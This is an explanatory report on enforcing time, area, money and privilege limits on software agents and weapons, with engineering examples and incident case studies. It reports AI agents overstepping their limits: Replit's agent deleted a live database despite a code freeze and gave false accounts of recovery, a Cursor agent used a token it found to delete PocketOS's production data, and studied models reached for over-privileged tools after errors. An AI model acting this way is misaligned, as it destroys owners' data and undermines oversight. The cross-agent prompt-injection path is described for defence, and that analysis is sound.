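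### Web certificates

A web certificate links a site's name to a cryptographic key, so that a browser can check that it has reached the real site. An issuer can revoke a certificate before it expires, for example after a company sells its web address. But many browsers accept the certificate if their revocation check gets no response, because otherwise a fault at the issuer would make its customers' sites unreachable. Anyone who controls the user's connection can block that check. Revocation is therefore unreliable, and ending trust in a certificate depends largely on its expiry date.

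In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates in stages. It also shortened how long an issuer can rely on an earlier check that the customer controls the web address.

| Certificate issued | Longest lifetime | Longest reuse of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
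| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

A shorter lifetime means more renewals, and each one can go wrong. Suppose a company has 1,000 certificates and 1 renewal in 1,000 fails. If it renews each certificate once a year, it can expect one failure a year. If it renews them every 30 days, it can expect about 12. If it renews 47-day certificates on day 30, it has 17 days to notice a failure and fix it. Few companies could manage this many renewals by hand, so shorter lifetimes push them towards automatic renewal.

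### When renewal makes a grant permanent

Automatic renewal can defeat the purpose of a deadline. If a scheduled program issues the purchasing agent a new credential at seven every morning, the agent's access has no end date, even though each credential lasts only 11 hours. The agent could still place orders after the owner had sold the business or stopped repairing tractors.

Refresh tokens can have the same effect. Google's normally have no fixed end date, but they stop working after six months without use. An agent that runs every day never reaches that limit, so its access stays open until someone cancels it, as a kill box does.

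A daily credential still has some value. It keeps working past that day only if a program renews it, so the owner can cut off the agent by stopping that program. A copy left in an old file stops working by evening. But neither benefit prompts anyone to ask whether the agent should still have access.

Each renewal should therefore check that the reason for the credential still holds. From 2029, a certificate issuer will have to confirm every ten days or so that a customer who keeps renewing still controls the web address. The renewal is automatic, but it fails if the customer no longer controls the address. The workshop's program could likewise issue a credential only on mornings when an open job sheet lists a missing part. The agent shouldn't be able to create that evidence itself, so the program should read the sheets directly.

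A program can't check whether the owner still wants the agent, so the owner can set a maximum total lifetime for the agent's access, after which a person has to approve a new grant. Vault has a setting for this. European payment rules require something similar when an app reads a customer's bank account: the customer has to log in to the bank again at least every 180 days. For the workshop, a monthly approval might be about right, since people would soon approve a daily request out of habit.

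The commander faces a similar choice with boxes. A brigade that attacks radars in the same valley every day could reissue yesterday's box with a new date. The time limit would still apply to each munition, but the judgement behind the box could be weeks old. The form should therefore require the signing officer to enter the date when scouts last observed the valley, and reject it if it is too old.

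### When expiry does harm

On 6 December 2018, an expired certificate in software from the equipment maker Ericsson cut off mobile data for O2 customers in Britain. Service didn't fully return until the next day. The outage affected up to 32 million people, including customers of other brands on O2's network. SoftBank in Japan used the same software and lost service the same day.

O2's network equipment stopped working when its certificate reached a preset expiry date, although nobody had decided to withdraw the network's authority. Every copy of the certificate had the same date, so they all failed together. Operators can reduce this risk by giving copies different expiry dates and setting an alarm for weeks beforehand. They can also give one non-essential machine a certificate that expires earlier, so that its failure serves as a warning.

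Expiry can also physically injure people. In March 2026 CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reported the research group Bellingcat's finding that images from Iran appeared to show Gator mines, which self-destruct. CBS News couldn't verify the images, and the US military command for the region declined to comment. Iranian state television reported several deaths. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that such a mine could explode hours or days after landing and injure people nearby who didn't know it was there. Self-destruction removes a lasting danger, but the explosion comes at a time bystanders can't predict. Disarming the mine would avoid the explosion but leave explosive on the ground.

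A software agent can do damage if its authority ends in the middle of a task. Suppose the purchasing agent's credentials all expire at six:

1. At 17:59:50, the agent orders a €380 pump.
2. The supplier accepts the order and charges the card.
3. At 18:00, the credentials expire before the agent has added an "on order" line to the stock list.
4. The next morning, the agent finds no pump in stock and no order on the list, so it buys another.

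The owner can prevent this in several ways. The agent can write "order pending" on the stock list before it contacts the supplier, so a half-finished purchase leaves a trace. It can attach a unique number to each order, and the supplier can treat a second request with the same number as a repeat. The order tool can refuse new orders after 17:55, which leaves five minutes to finish the last one. The owner can also issue a second credential that lasts until 18:30 but only allows the agent to check existing orders and record them.

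### Trusted clocks

Expiry works only if the system it limits can't change the clock it depends on. If the agent's own program checked whether it was past six o'clock, anyone who could reset the clock on the agent's computer could extend the agent's authority. The supplier's service should therefore compare the expiry time with its own clock.

Clocks on different machines can disagree, so many services accept a credential for a short time after its deadline. Kerberos, a login system for office networks, allows a difference of five minutes by default. With that tolerance, a credential meant to last five minutes could work for ten. A server that leases files should wait a little longer than the lease before passing a file to someone else, because a holder whose clock runs slow may still be using it.

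A shared time source can also be wrong. On 19 November 2012, two time servers at the US Naval Observatory gave out dates in the year 2000 for about an hour. A computer that used those dates would have accepted credentials that had expired years before, and might have rejected new ones as not yet valid.

Forged satellite signals could give the munition a false time as well as a false position, but it can measure its window without satellites by counting from launch. A cheap quartz timer that drifts by 20 parts per million would be wrong by less than a tenth of a second after 65 minutes. If the munition's power fails and the counter restarts at zero, it should treat the window as closed, because otherwise a loose wire could give it a second window.

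A mine's battery is a crude backup for its timer. Temperature affects how fast the battery drains, so it is too imprecise for a four-hour deadline, but it still runs out if the timer has broken.

### What happens at the edge of a limit

Limits on area, money and number also require someone to decide beforehand what the machine does when it reaches them. It can abort, ask a person, wait, return or finish its current step.

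An agent can abort safely if stopping partway does no harm, as when it is only comparing prices. A munition that aborts still has to reach the quarry, which could be 14.4 km away if it starts from the opposite corner of the box, a flight of just over seven minutes. It should disarm first, so that a navigation error on the way leads to a crash without an explosion. The commander also has to include that flight time when reserving airspace.

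Asking for approval is safe if someone can answer in time and the machine does nothing risky while it waits. The machine has to treat silence as a refusal, as the directive requires of a weapon that is out of contact with its operators.

Waiting suits a limit that resets, such as the workshop's weekly cap, but the facts may change in the meantime. If the agent waits until Monday to buy a gearbox, it should check again that the job is still open and the price is the same. Waiting is the wrong choice for an armed weapon whose target hasn't appeared, because civilians may arrive.

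Many small drones return to their take-off point when they lose the signal, which is safe if the route is clear and the drone carries nothing dangerous. The munition would have just enough fuel at the end of its window to fly the 50 km back, but it would carry explosives over the brigade's own troops and show the enemy where it came from. The software equivalent, undoing what the agent has done, is safe only if nobody has acted on the change. Restoring the morning's copy of the stock list would erase every entry the mechanics had made since.

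When authority expires mid-step, finishing the step makes sense if it is short and interrupting it would be worse. The machine also has to account for how long a step takes, so that it doesn't start one it can't finish in time. A munition whose final dive takes 20 seconds should not begin an attack in the last 20 seconds of its window. For an AI agent, ordinary code should define the step, because a language model might treat a whole shopping list as one step.

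The right response can differ from one limit to the next, even for the same machine.

| Limit reached | Munition | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start no new attack, disarm, fly to the quarry | Start no new order, finish and record the last one |
| Area or allowlist | Turn back into the box before reaching the edge | Refuse the address and continue with the listed suppliers |
| Target class or type of purchase | Ignore the signal and keep searching | Ask the owner |
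| Number or money | One attack uses up the munition | Wait for the weekly total to fall, or ask if the part is urgent |

The munition has to start turning before it reaches the edge because its position is uncertain and it can't turn on the spot. If its navigation may be wrong by 300 metres and it needs 500 metres to turn, it should start turning at least 800 metres inside the edge.

Each response also needs a fallback. If the agent asks about an urgent pump while the owner is on a flight, the request and the order should both lapse after an hour or two. Damage may keep the munition from reaching the quarry, so the commander can either list a second crash site or accept that it will come down wherever it is. In the second case, the commander should treat the whole box as ground where a disarmed munition might fall, and mark it for the disposal team.

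## Choosing what enforces the limits

A limit is only as strong as the component that enforces it. Some component has to disarm the warhead when the munition's window closes, or refuse when the purchasing agent tries to order a €420 pump. That component might be the software that chose the action, a separate program on the same machine or a bank in another city.

### The reference monitor

In 1972, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might write programs to reach files they weren't cleared to see. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

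- **Always invoked.** No request may go around it. If designers suspend the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- **Tamper-proof.** The programs it restricts can't alter it.
- **Small enough to verify.** People can analyse and test all of it.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write a file, the program called the supervisor, the core of the operating system, which mostly ran with that restriction switched off, so the hardware's check was not always invoked. The supervisor couldn't serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Testers had also broken into the system repeatedly.

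The workshop owner could enforce the €400 cap in five places, which meet Anderson's requirements to different degrees.

| Where | How the cap works there | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The prompt tells the model to spend at most €400 per order | No, the model may not apply it | No, text the model reads later may override it | No, the result depends on the whole model |
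| Training | The developer trains the model to respect caps | No, training only makes compliance likelier | Partly, since text can't change the training but can change the behaviour | No |
| Checker beside the model | The surrounding program rejects larger orders | Only if every order goes through it | Only if the agent can't edit or stop it | Yes, if it is short, ordinary code |
| Operating system | The agent can connect only to a proxy, a go-between program that rejects larger orders | Yes, for everything in the sandbox | Yes, barring faults in the operating system | The proxy is, the operating system isn't |
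| Resource | The card issuer declines larger payments | Yes, for that card | Yes, if the agent has no login to change the cap | The rule is simple, but the owner can't inspect the issuer's system |

The enforcers lower in the table are harder to get around but have less information about the order. For example, the card issuer receives an amount and a payee, while the model has read the job sheet.

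### A code freeze stated in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, an online programming service. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted the app's live database. He had declared a code freeze, and his instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

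Lemkin and Replit both confirm the deletion. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's post of 18 July and the reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who wrote that the event was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

The size of the loss is less certain. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, based on Lemkin's posts. Tom's Hardware traces similar figures to the agent's own replies, some of which were wrong. Lemkin said the agent had fabricated reports and user data and told him recovery was impossible. But The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reports that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit recovered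 the data, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence of the cause.

The freeze was a sentence in the model's working text, and no other component checked the agent's commands against it. According to the aggregator PulseAugur, Replit acknowledged when announcing its later fix that each app had used a single database for both development and live customer data. The agent needed write access to that database to build the app, and the same access let it delete customers' records.

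Within 72 hours, Masad announced that Replit would separate the development and production databases, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, and for most apps the agent can read live data only through a read-only copy. The same mistaken command would therefore destroy test data.

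The agent writes the app's code, and the published app connects to the live database, so faulty code could still delete customer records. A person who wants to enforce a freeze should therefore also block publication until the freeze ends.

### What instructions, labels and training change

Lemkin's case shows that an instruction can fail, but not how often this happens. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured a related failure, in which agents use more powerful tools than they need. They wrote 544 simulated tasks and, for each one, gave the agent three ordinary tools and three with broader powers. Any one of the six could complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error.

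In one task, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned a message that the service was briefly unreachable, with an instruction to retry. The agent instead called an administrator's tool that forced the entry and skipped the normal checks. The researchers counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

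Six of the 11 models chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models did this more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Parkinson and colleagues reran the tasks on eight models with an instruction to use the least powerful tool, with the privilege labels described earlier, and with both. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, show why it helps to measure more than one outcome.

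| What the researchers added | Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the rate of early use of powerful tools, but only a few more runs finished without using one. In one task, the unlabelled agent tried one ordinary tool before switching to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching to the same powerful one. With both labels and instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which then worked. Even so, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of the runs with both. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, not the newer Sonnet 5.5 they had used to draft the labels, so newer models may behave differently.

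The effect of training on over-privileged tool use depends on what the training teaches. Yang and colleagues tested a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's harmful-behaviour score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. They then trained other models to retry ordinary tools and to use powerful ones only as a last resort. This cut Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

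In both studies, all six tools were available throughout, and no component refused a call. An owner who removes the three powerful tools cuts their use to zero, whatever the model. Christodorescu and colleagues explain the difference through the trusted computing base, the components a system's security depends on. Training a model never to do something makes that behaviour less likely, by an amount that depends on the input. Christodorescu and colleagues compare relying on such a model to relying on a processor that blocks forbidden operations only most of the time.

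### Checkers and sandboxes

Progent's rules and CaMeL's interpreter both sit between the model and its tools, and both are ordinary code that a person can read and test. But a rule about the order tool can't stop an agent from sending an order directly to a supplier's website if it also has a general tool that runs any command. To prevent this, the owner can remove the general tool or have the operating system restrict what its commands can reach.

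Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code takes the second approach. Its sandbox uses existing operating system features, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, to restrict each command and any program the command starts.

- **Files.** A command can read and write in the current project's directory, but it can't change files outside it.
- **Network.** A command can't connect to the internet directly. Its only route is a proxy that runs outside the sandbox, allows connections to approved addresses and asks the user about new ones.

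If the proxy fails, the command loses its connection and does not gain open network access. Users can adjust both sets of restrictions. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

The file and network limits depend on each other. An agent that could connect anywhere could send out a secret file, and one that could change any file might alter the system and gain network access. Anthropic describes the file limit mainly as a limit on changes, so anyone who also wants to keep a file from being read should check the settings.

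A version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers adds a second proxy to enforce limits on GitHub access. The user's real GitHub credential never enters the sandbox. The agent has a scoped credential that works only with this proxy. The proxy checks each request, for instance to confirm that the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch (a separate line of work on the same code), then attaches the real credential and forwards the request.

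Anthropic's claim that the sandbox fully isolates even a successful prompt injection is too strong, because a hijacked agent could still damage the project's own files or send bad code to the permitted branch. The sandbox limits the damage to things the user chose to expose.

The operating system is also far too large to meet Anderson's size requirement. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code. In 2009, Australian researchers published a machine-checked proof that seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, behaves as its specification requires. Few agents run on a kernel with such a proof, so operators depend on installing security fixes promptly.

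### Enforcers on board

A munition that has lost its link needs an external enforcer on board, and some rockets already carry one.

For decades, a safety officer on the ground tracked each rocket and sent a radio command to end the flight if it threatened people below. This method depends on the radio link between the rocket and the ground. In May 2017, on the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, misconfigured ground equipment stopped receiving data from the rocket. Safety officials ended the flight about four minutes after launch, and Rocket Lab's investigation found nothing wrong with the rocket.

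Other rockets carry an autonomous flight termination unit, which SpaceX's Falcon 9 first used as its main safety system in February 2017. The unit has its own processors and works separately from the guidance computer. Before launch, safety staff load fixed rules, such as lines on a map that the rocket must not cross. In flight, the unit works out the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. If the rocket breaks a rule, the unit shuts down the engines or fires charges that break the rocket apart. The guidance computer can't change the rules or overrule the decision.

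The enforcer also needs enough physical power to carry out its decision. On Starship's first full test flight, in April 2023, the unit fired its charges as designed, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. SpaceX then strengthened the system.

A weapon's fuze, the device that sets off the warhead, has a simpler on-board mechanism for enforcing limits. The US military's fuze design standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent locks, each released by a different physical effect of launch or flight. In a shell, for example, the shock of firing might release one and the spin of flight the other. In many designs, a barrier also separates the sensitive detonator from the main explosive until both locks open. The standard limits the probability that a fuze arms or fires before the arming sequence begins to one in a million.

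A mechanical fuze meets Anderson's requirements well. The warhead can't detonate as intended without it, software can't rewrite it, and engineers can test thousands of copies. But it has no information about the target, so both locks open normally even if the warhead is heading for a hospital. A fuze also mainly keeps the warhead from arming too early, so the munition in the valley needs a second device to stop it from attacking too late, such as a separate timer circuit that permanently disarms the warhead at minute 65.

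### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a more ambitious on-board enforcer in work published from 2007. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Other software in the robot proposes an attack, and the governor must approve it before the weapon can fire:

1. It collects information about the target and its surroundings from the robot's sensors and mission data.
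2. It compares the attack with prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks it if it breaks any of them.
3. It looks for at least one rule that requires the attack, such as an order to engage that type of target, and blocks the attack if it finds none.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians from the available weapons and aiming points and picks the least harmful option. If the harm is still too great for the target's military importance, it blocks the attack.

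The design meets the requirement that the check is always invoked, because the governor sits on the only path to the trigger. It does less well on the other two. The governor is part of the weapon's own software, so a faulty update or an intruder could affect both it and the programs it restrains. The governor's rule-checking code might be short enough to verify, but its result depends on recognition software that decides whether a building is a hospital, and on a numerical threshold for excessive harm.

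Engineers could move the governor to a separate computer and lock its rules before launch. Proposals to bar weapons from changing their own mission parameters have a similar aim. But if the governor used the same camera, it would still approve an attack when the camera's software misclassified an ambulance as an armoured vehicle. Independent sensors would reduce that risk but add weight and cost.

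### Where external enforcement fails

An external enforcer checks an action but not its purpose. The same command to delete every record can be routine on a test database and disastrous on a live one. Replit solved most of this problem by separating the databases, so that each purpose had its own address. The workshop owner could similarly issue one card for routine stock and another, with a higher cap, for urgent repairs. The GitHub proxy has the same weakness, since it checks the branch but not the quality of the code.

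Enforcement also leaves the agent free to choose among its permitted actions, and instructions and labels can still influence that choice.

The enforcer's information may also be false. Anderson's proposal depends on the computer identifying every user correctly and on the hardware working. An area limit similarly depends on an accurate position. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas used false GPS signals to steer a yacht off course, with the owner's permission, without setting off any alarms on board. An independent unit that relied only on GPS would have accepted the same false position.

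The munition can compare the satellite position with an inertial estimate, which starts from the known launch point and needs no outside signal. The estimate's error grows during the flight and might reach, say, 600 metres by the time the window closes. If the two positions are then 3 km apart, one of them has failed, and the munition should disarm its warhead.

A false signal that shifts the position by less than 600 metres could be mistaken for ordinary drift, so the commander should allow for an error of that size at the edges of the box. Because the munition also needs 500 metres to turn, it should start turning 1,100 metres inside the edge instead of the 800 metres calculated earlier. It can then fly without turning back in about 57 of the box's 96 km².

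### Matching limits to enforcers

A good starting point is to enforce each limit in the component that the agent or weapon can least affect, among those with the information to check it. The two invented cases might then look like this.

| Limit | Munition | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Timer circuit that disarms the warhead | Supplier's service checks the credential's expiry |
| Area or addresses | Separate position unit that can disarm the warhead | Proxy outside the sandbox |
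| Target class or type of purchase | Receiver that covers only the needed frequencies, then matching software | Order tool that takes the part number from the job sheet |
| Number or money | One warhead | Card issuer enforces the caps |

The target class is the hardest limit to move out of the weapon's main software, because checking it requires recognizing the target. A receiver that can't pick up the airport radar's frequency enforces part of this limit in hardware. But it can't exclude a civilian radar on the same frequency as the military one, so the engagement box still has to leave out such radars.

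The agent's instructions should still state the limits, so that it doesn't waste steps on calls an enforcer will refuse. The wording of the refusal may matter too. In the tool experiments, temporary errors led agents to try more powerful tools, and an agent might react the same way to a refusal that looks like a fault. The order tool should therefore reply that the €420 pump exceeds the owner's cap and that the agent should message the owner.

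## Finding limits that are too loose

An enforcer applies whatever limit it receives, even one that allows far too much. A loose limit rarely draws complaints, so the owner or commander has to look for it. There are three common signs:

- **Authority that nobody uses.** A program that has only ever read the stock list may also have permission to delete it.
- **Permissions that are dangerous together.** One agent reads strangers' web pages and another handles customers' bills. If both use the same stock list, text from a web page can reach the agent that holds the bills.
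- **Limits that aren't in force.** An owner may rely on a €2,000 budget that the payment software records but doesn't enforce.

### The Tornado

The Patriot is a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets, killing three people.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the first case. On 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq was descending to a base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system queried the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe), a device that answers coded radio signals, and got no reply. The crew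 had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including a target class that was too wide. Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. Treating a missing reply as a sign of hostility also reversed the fail-safe rule, because a broken transmitter made an attack more likely.

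Several factors involved missing identification. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the flight. The Patriot battery could have used an unencrypted mode common to all coalition aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

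The crew also trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do. They had learned to react quickly and engage early, and had trained on generic threats but not false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

A separate investigation by US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). An audit that checked only whether the crew had obeyed its limits would therefore have found no fault, because the limits themselves allowed the attack.

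### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot units shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq as it returned to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Public accounts of the case differ.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on decades of work on the system as an Army psychologist. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby, so the computer could select a target but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

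The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary, which doesn't mention the standby procedure. According to the summary, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched. The summary doesn't explain how operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile.

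The accounts disagree about whether the command centre meant to fire, but in both, people accepted a false classification. If Hawley is right, an order that sounded like preparation removed the limit that the standby check was supposed to provide. The matching reports in Central Command's version seemed to confirm each other, but Patriot batteries share a design, so a common fault can mislead all of them.

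| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Target class too wide | Yes, the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world | Not established; Hawley blames a false track caused by interference |
| Missing identification | Faulty IFF on the aircraft, codes not loaded at the battery, poor communications | The public accounts don't say whether IFF failed in this case |
| Trust in the system | The crew fired within about a minute, as trained | Operators took matching reports as proof, and automatic mode launched the missile |

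### What the inquiries recommended

The British inquiry made 12 recommendations. The published ones include research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between the staffs who plan and use airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added a check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The RAF could make these changes itself, but it couldn't rewrite Patriot's target criteria, so the inquiry asked British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

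The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered both shootdowns. It wanted the Pentagon to fix the encrypted IFF mode, which had "performed very poorly", and to give batteries a better picture of the airspace around them. It also called for safe return corridors for aircraft, and for changes to software, displays and training that would give Patriot operators more control.

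The board pointed out that the largely automatic Patriot system suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook 1 friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, the multiplication used to size an engagement box would give about four false targets, nearly half the number of real ones.

Patriot's success against missiles hid this weakness. The board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army had designed the system around its crews, reports that operational tests had already shown the computer misclassifying aircraft and missiles. The developers never fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training didn't cover it. Many exercises had also revealed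 the IFF faults, and the board was puzzled that these had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI coding agent found a credential with far more authority than its task needed. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, published an account about 30 hours later. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, events unfolded as follows:

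1. On 24 April, an agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran in the coding program Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
2. The agent met a credential that didn't work and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the hosting company Railway.
3. It searched for a way to do this and found a token in an unrelated file. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
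4. The token also worked for every other command that Railway's interface accepts, including deleting live data. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The newest separate backup was three months old.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a production database using a long-lived, account-wide token it found on a developer's machine. Abdelwahab adds on Railway's blog that the interface the agent used carried out such deletions immediately, while the company's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. Railway later recovered all the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made either way.

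Crane also claims that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. But Railway's *Public API* describes project tokens that work in only one environment, and a token limited to staging couldn't have touched the live database. PocketOS needed its token to manage web addresses, though. If those belonged to its live service, the token would have needed access to the live environment, and only a limit on operations, such as "change web addresses and nothing else", would have helped.

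The incident shows all three signs that limits are too loose. PocketOS did not need the token to be able to delete volumes. Access to a developer's files and a token in one of those files were harmless separately but dangerous together. PocketOS had separated its staging and live systems, but the token worked in both.

A thief can use such a token as easily as an agent can. In August 2025, attackers stole login tokens from Drift, a chat tool that companies connect to their customer records, and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. The tokens worked without passwords, and some were long-lived refresh tokens.

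### Comparing granted with used

The simplest audit is to list every permission an agent holds and check the logs for when it last used each one. Some cloud providers automate this. Amazon Web Services, for example, can draft a narrower set of permissions from up to 90 days of recorded activity. The owner of PocketOS's token could have seen that the token had only ever been used to change web addresses.

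Microsoft reported in 2023 that the people and programs in its customers' cloud accounts used about 1% of the permissions they held. Microsoft sold a product for trimming permissions at the time, and the figure predates most AI agents, so it is a rough guide at best.

An agent may still need a permission it rarely uses. An agent that files a yearly tax return may not need its permission for 11 months, so a 90-day audit would remove it. The owner can remove the standing permission anyway and grant it again for a week each year.

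Even a permission in regular use can be unnecessary. The models that Yang and colleagues tested often picked a powerful tool when an ordinary one would have worked, and the logs of an agent with that habit would show the powerful tool in regular use. An auditor should therefore also check whether a weaker tool could have done each job.

### Measuring what remains open

A defence can block every attack in a test and still leave an agent with much more access than it needs, because the test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. Parkinson and colleagues mention a benchmark, Ajar, that measures the remaining privilege instead.

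An owner can do a rough version of this by hand by counting, for each step of a task, the actions that the rules allow but the step doesn't need. For example, an agent might have to record one delivery in a stock list of 3,000 lines. If the rules allow it to edit any line, it can edit 2,999 lines unnecessarily. If they allow it to edit only the 12 lines marked "on order", that number falls to 11. Both sets of rules might block every attack in a test, but the second leaves much less for a new attack to damage.

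As with caps on tool calls, the count should also reflect how much harm each action could do.

### Auditing combinations

Reviewing one agent at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the workshop adds a bookkeeping agent that never visits web pages but reads the stock list to value the parts, reads customers' bills and sends emails. The purchasing agent reads suppliers' web pages but has no sensitive data. If it can write a free-text note beside each "on order" line in the stock list, a supplier's page could lead it to write a note telling the bookkeeping agent to email out the bills.

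Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such paths before anyone runs the agents. The method arranges a company's resources as a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, departments at depth 1 and so on. The distance between two resources is

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two resources in different departments are at least 0.5 apart, and two in the same department are at most 0.25 apart.

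One agent can influence another if it can write something that the other reads. The method then finds the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. If the distance reaches a threshold set by the company, the method draws an arrow from the first agent to the second. In the workshop, the stock list belongs to the parts department and the bills to accounts. With an F of 1.5, the distance is 0.75, so a threshold of 0.4 would flag the pair.

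If two agents can message each other, the method counts influence in both directions, because a reply can carry planted instructions too. It also identifies agents that can approve access to data they can't read themselves. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a company with many agents needs a program to run these checks.

The arrows show possible influence, and Parisel doesn't claim that data flows along them. The threshold can also hide problems. At 0.4, the method would ignore two agents in the same department, even if one read strangers' emails and the other held every customer's bank details. The company can lower the threshold, but it will then have more pairs to review. Once the workshop owner knows about the path, they can easily fix it by limiting the "on order" line to a job number and a date, with no room for other text.

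### Rehearsing in the real setting

A written limit may differ from the one in force, and the surest way to find out is to try something that the limit forbids. The workshop owner could run these tests with the agent's own credentials, because the owner's login probably has more access:

- Order a €401 part and check that the card issuer declines the payment.
- Use the agent's credential at one minute past six.
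- Try to open the payroll folder and an unlisted website from inside the sandbox.
- Run two copies of the agent at once and check that they share the weekly cap.

The system should refuse each test action, but the owner should choose actions that are easy to reverse in case it doesn't. PocketOS could have created an empty volume and tried to delete it with the web-address token.

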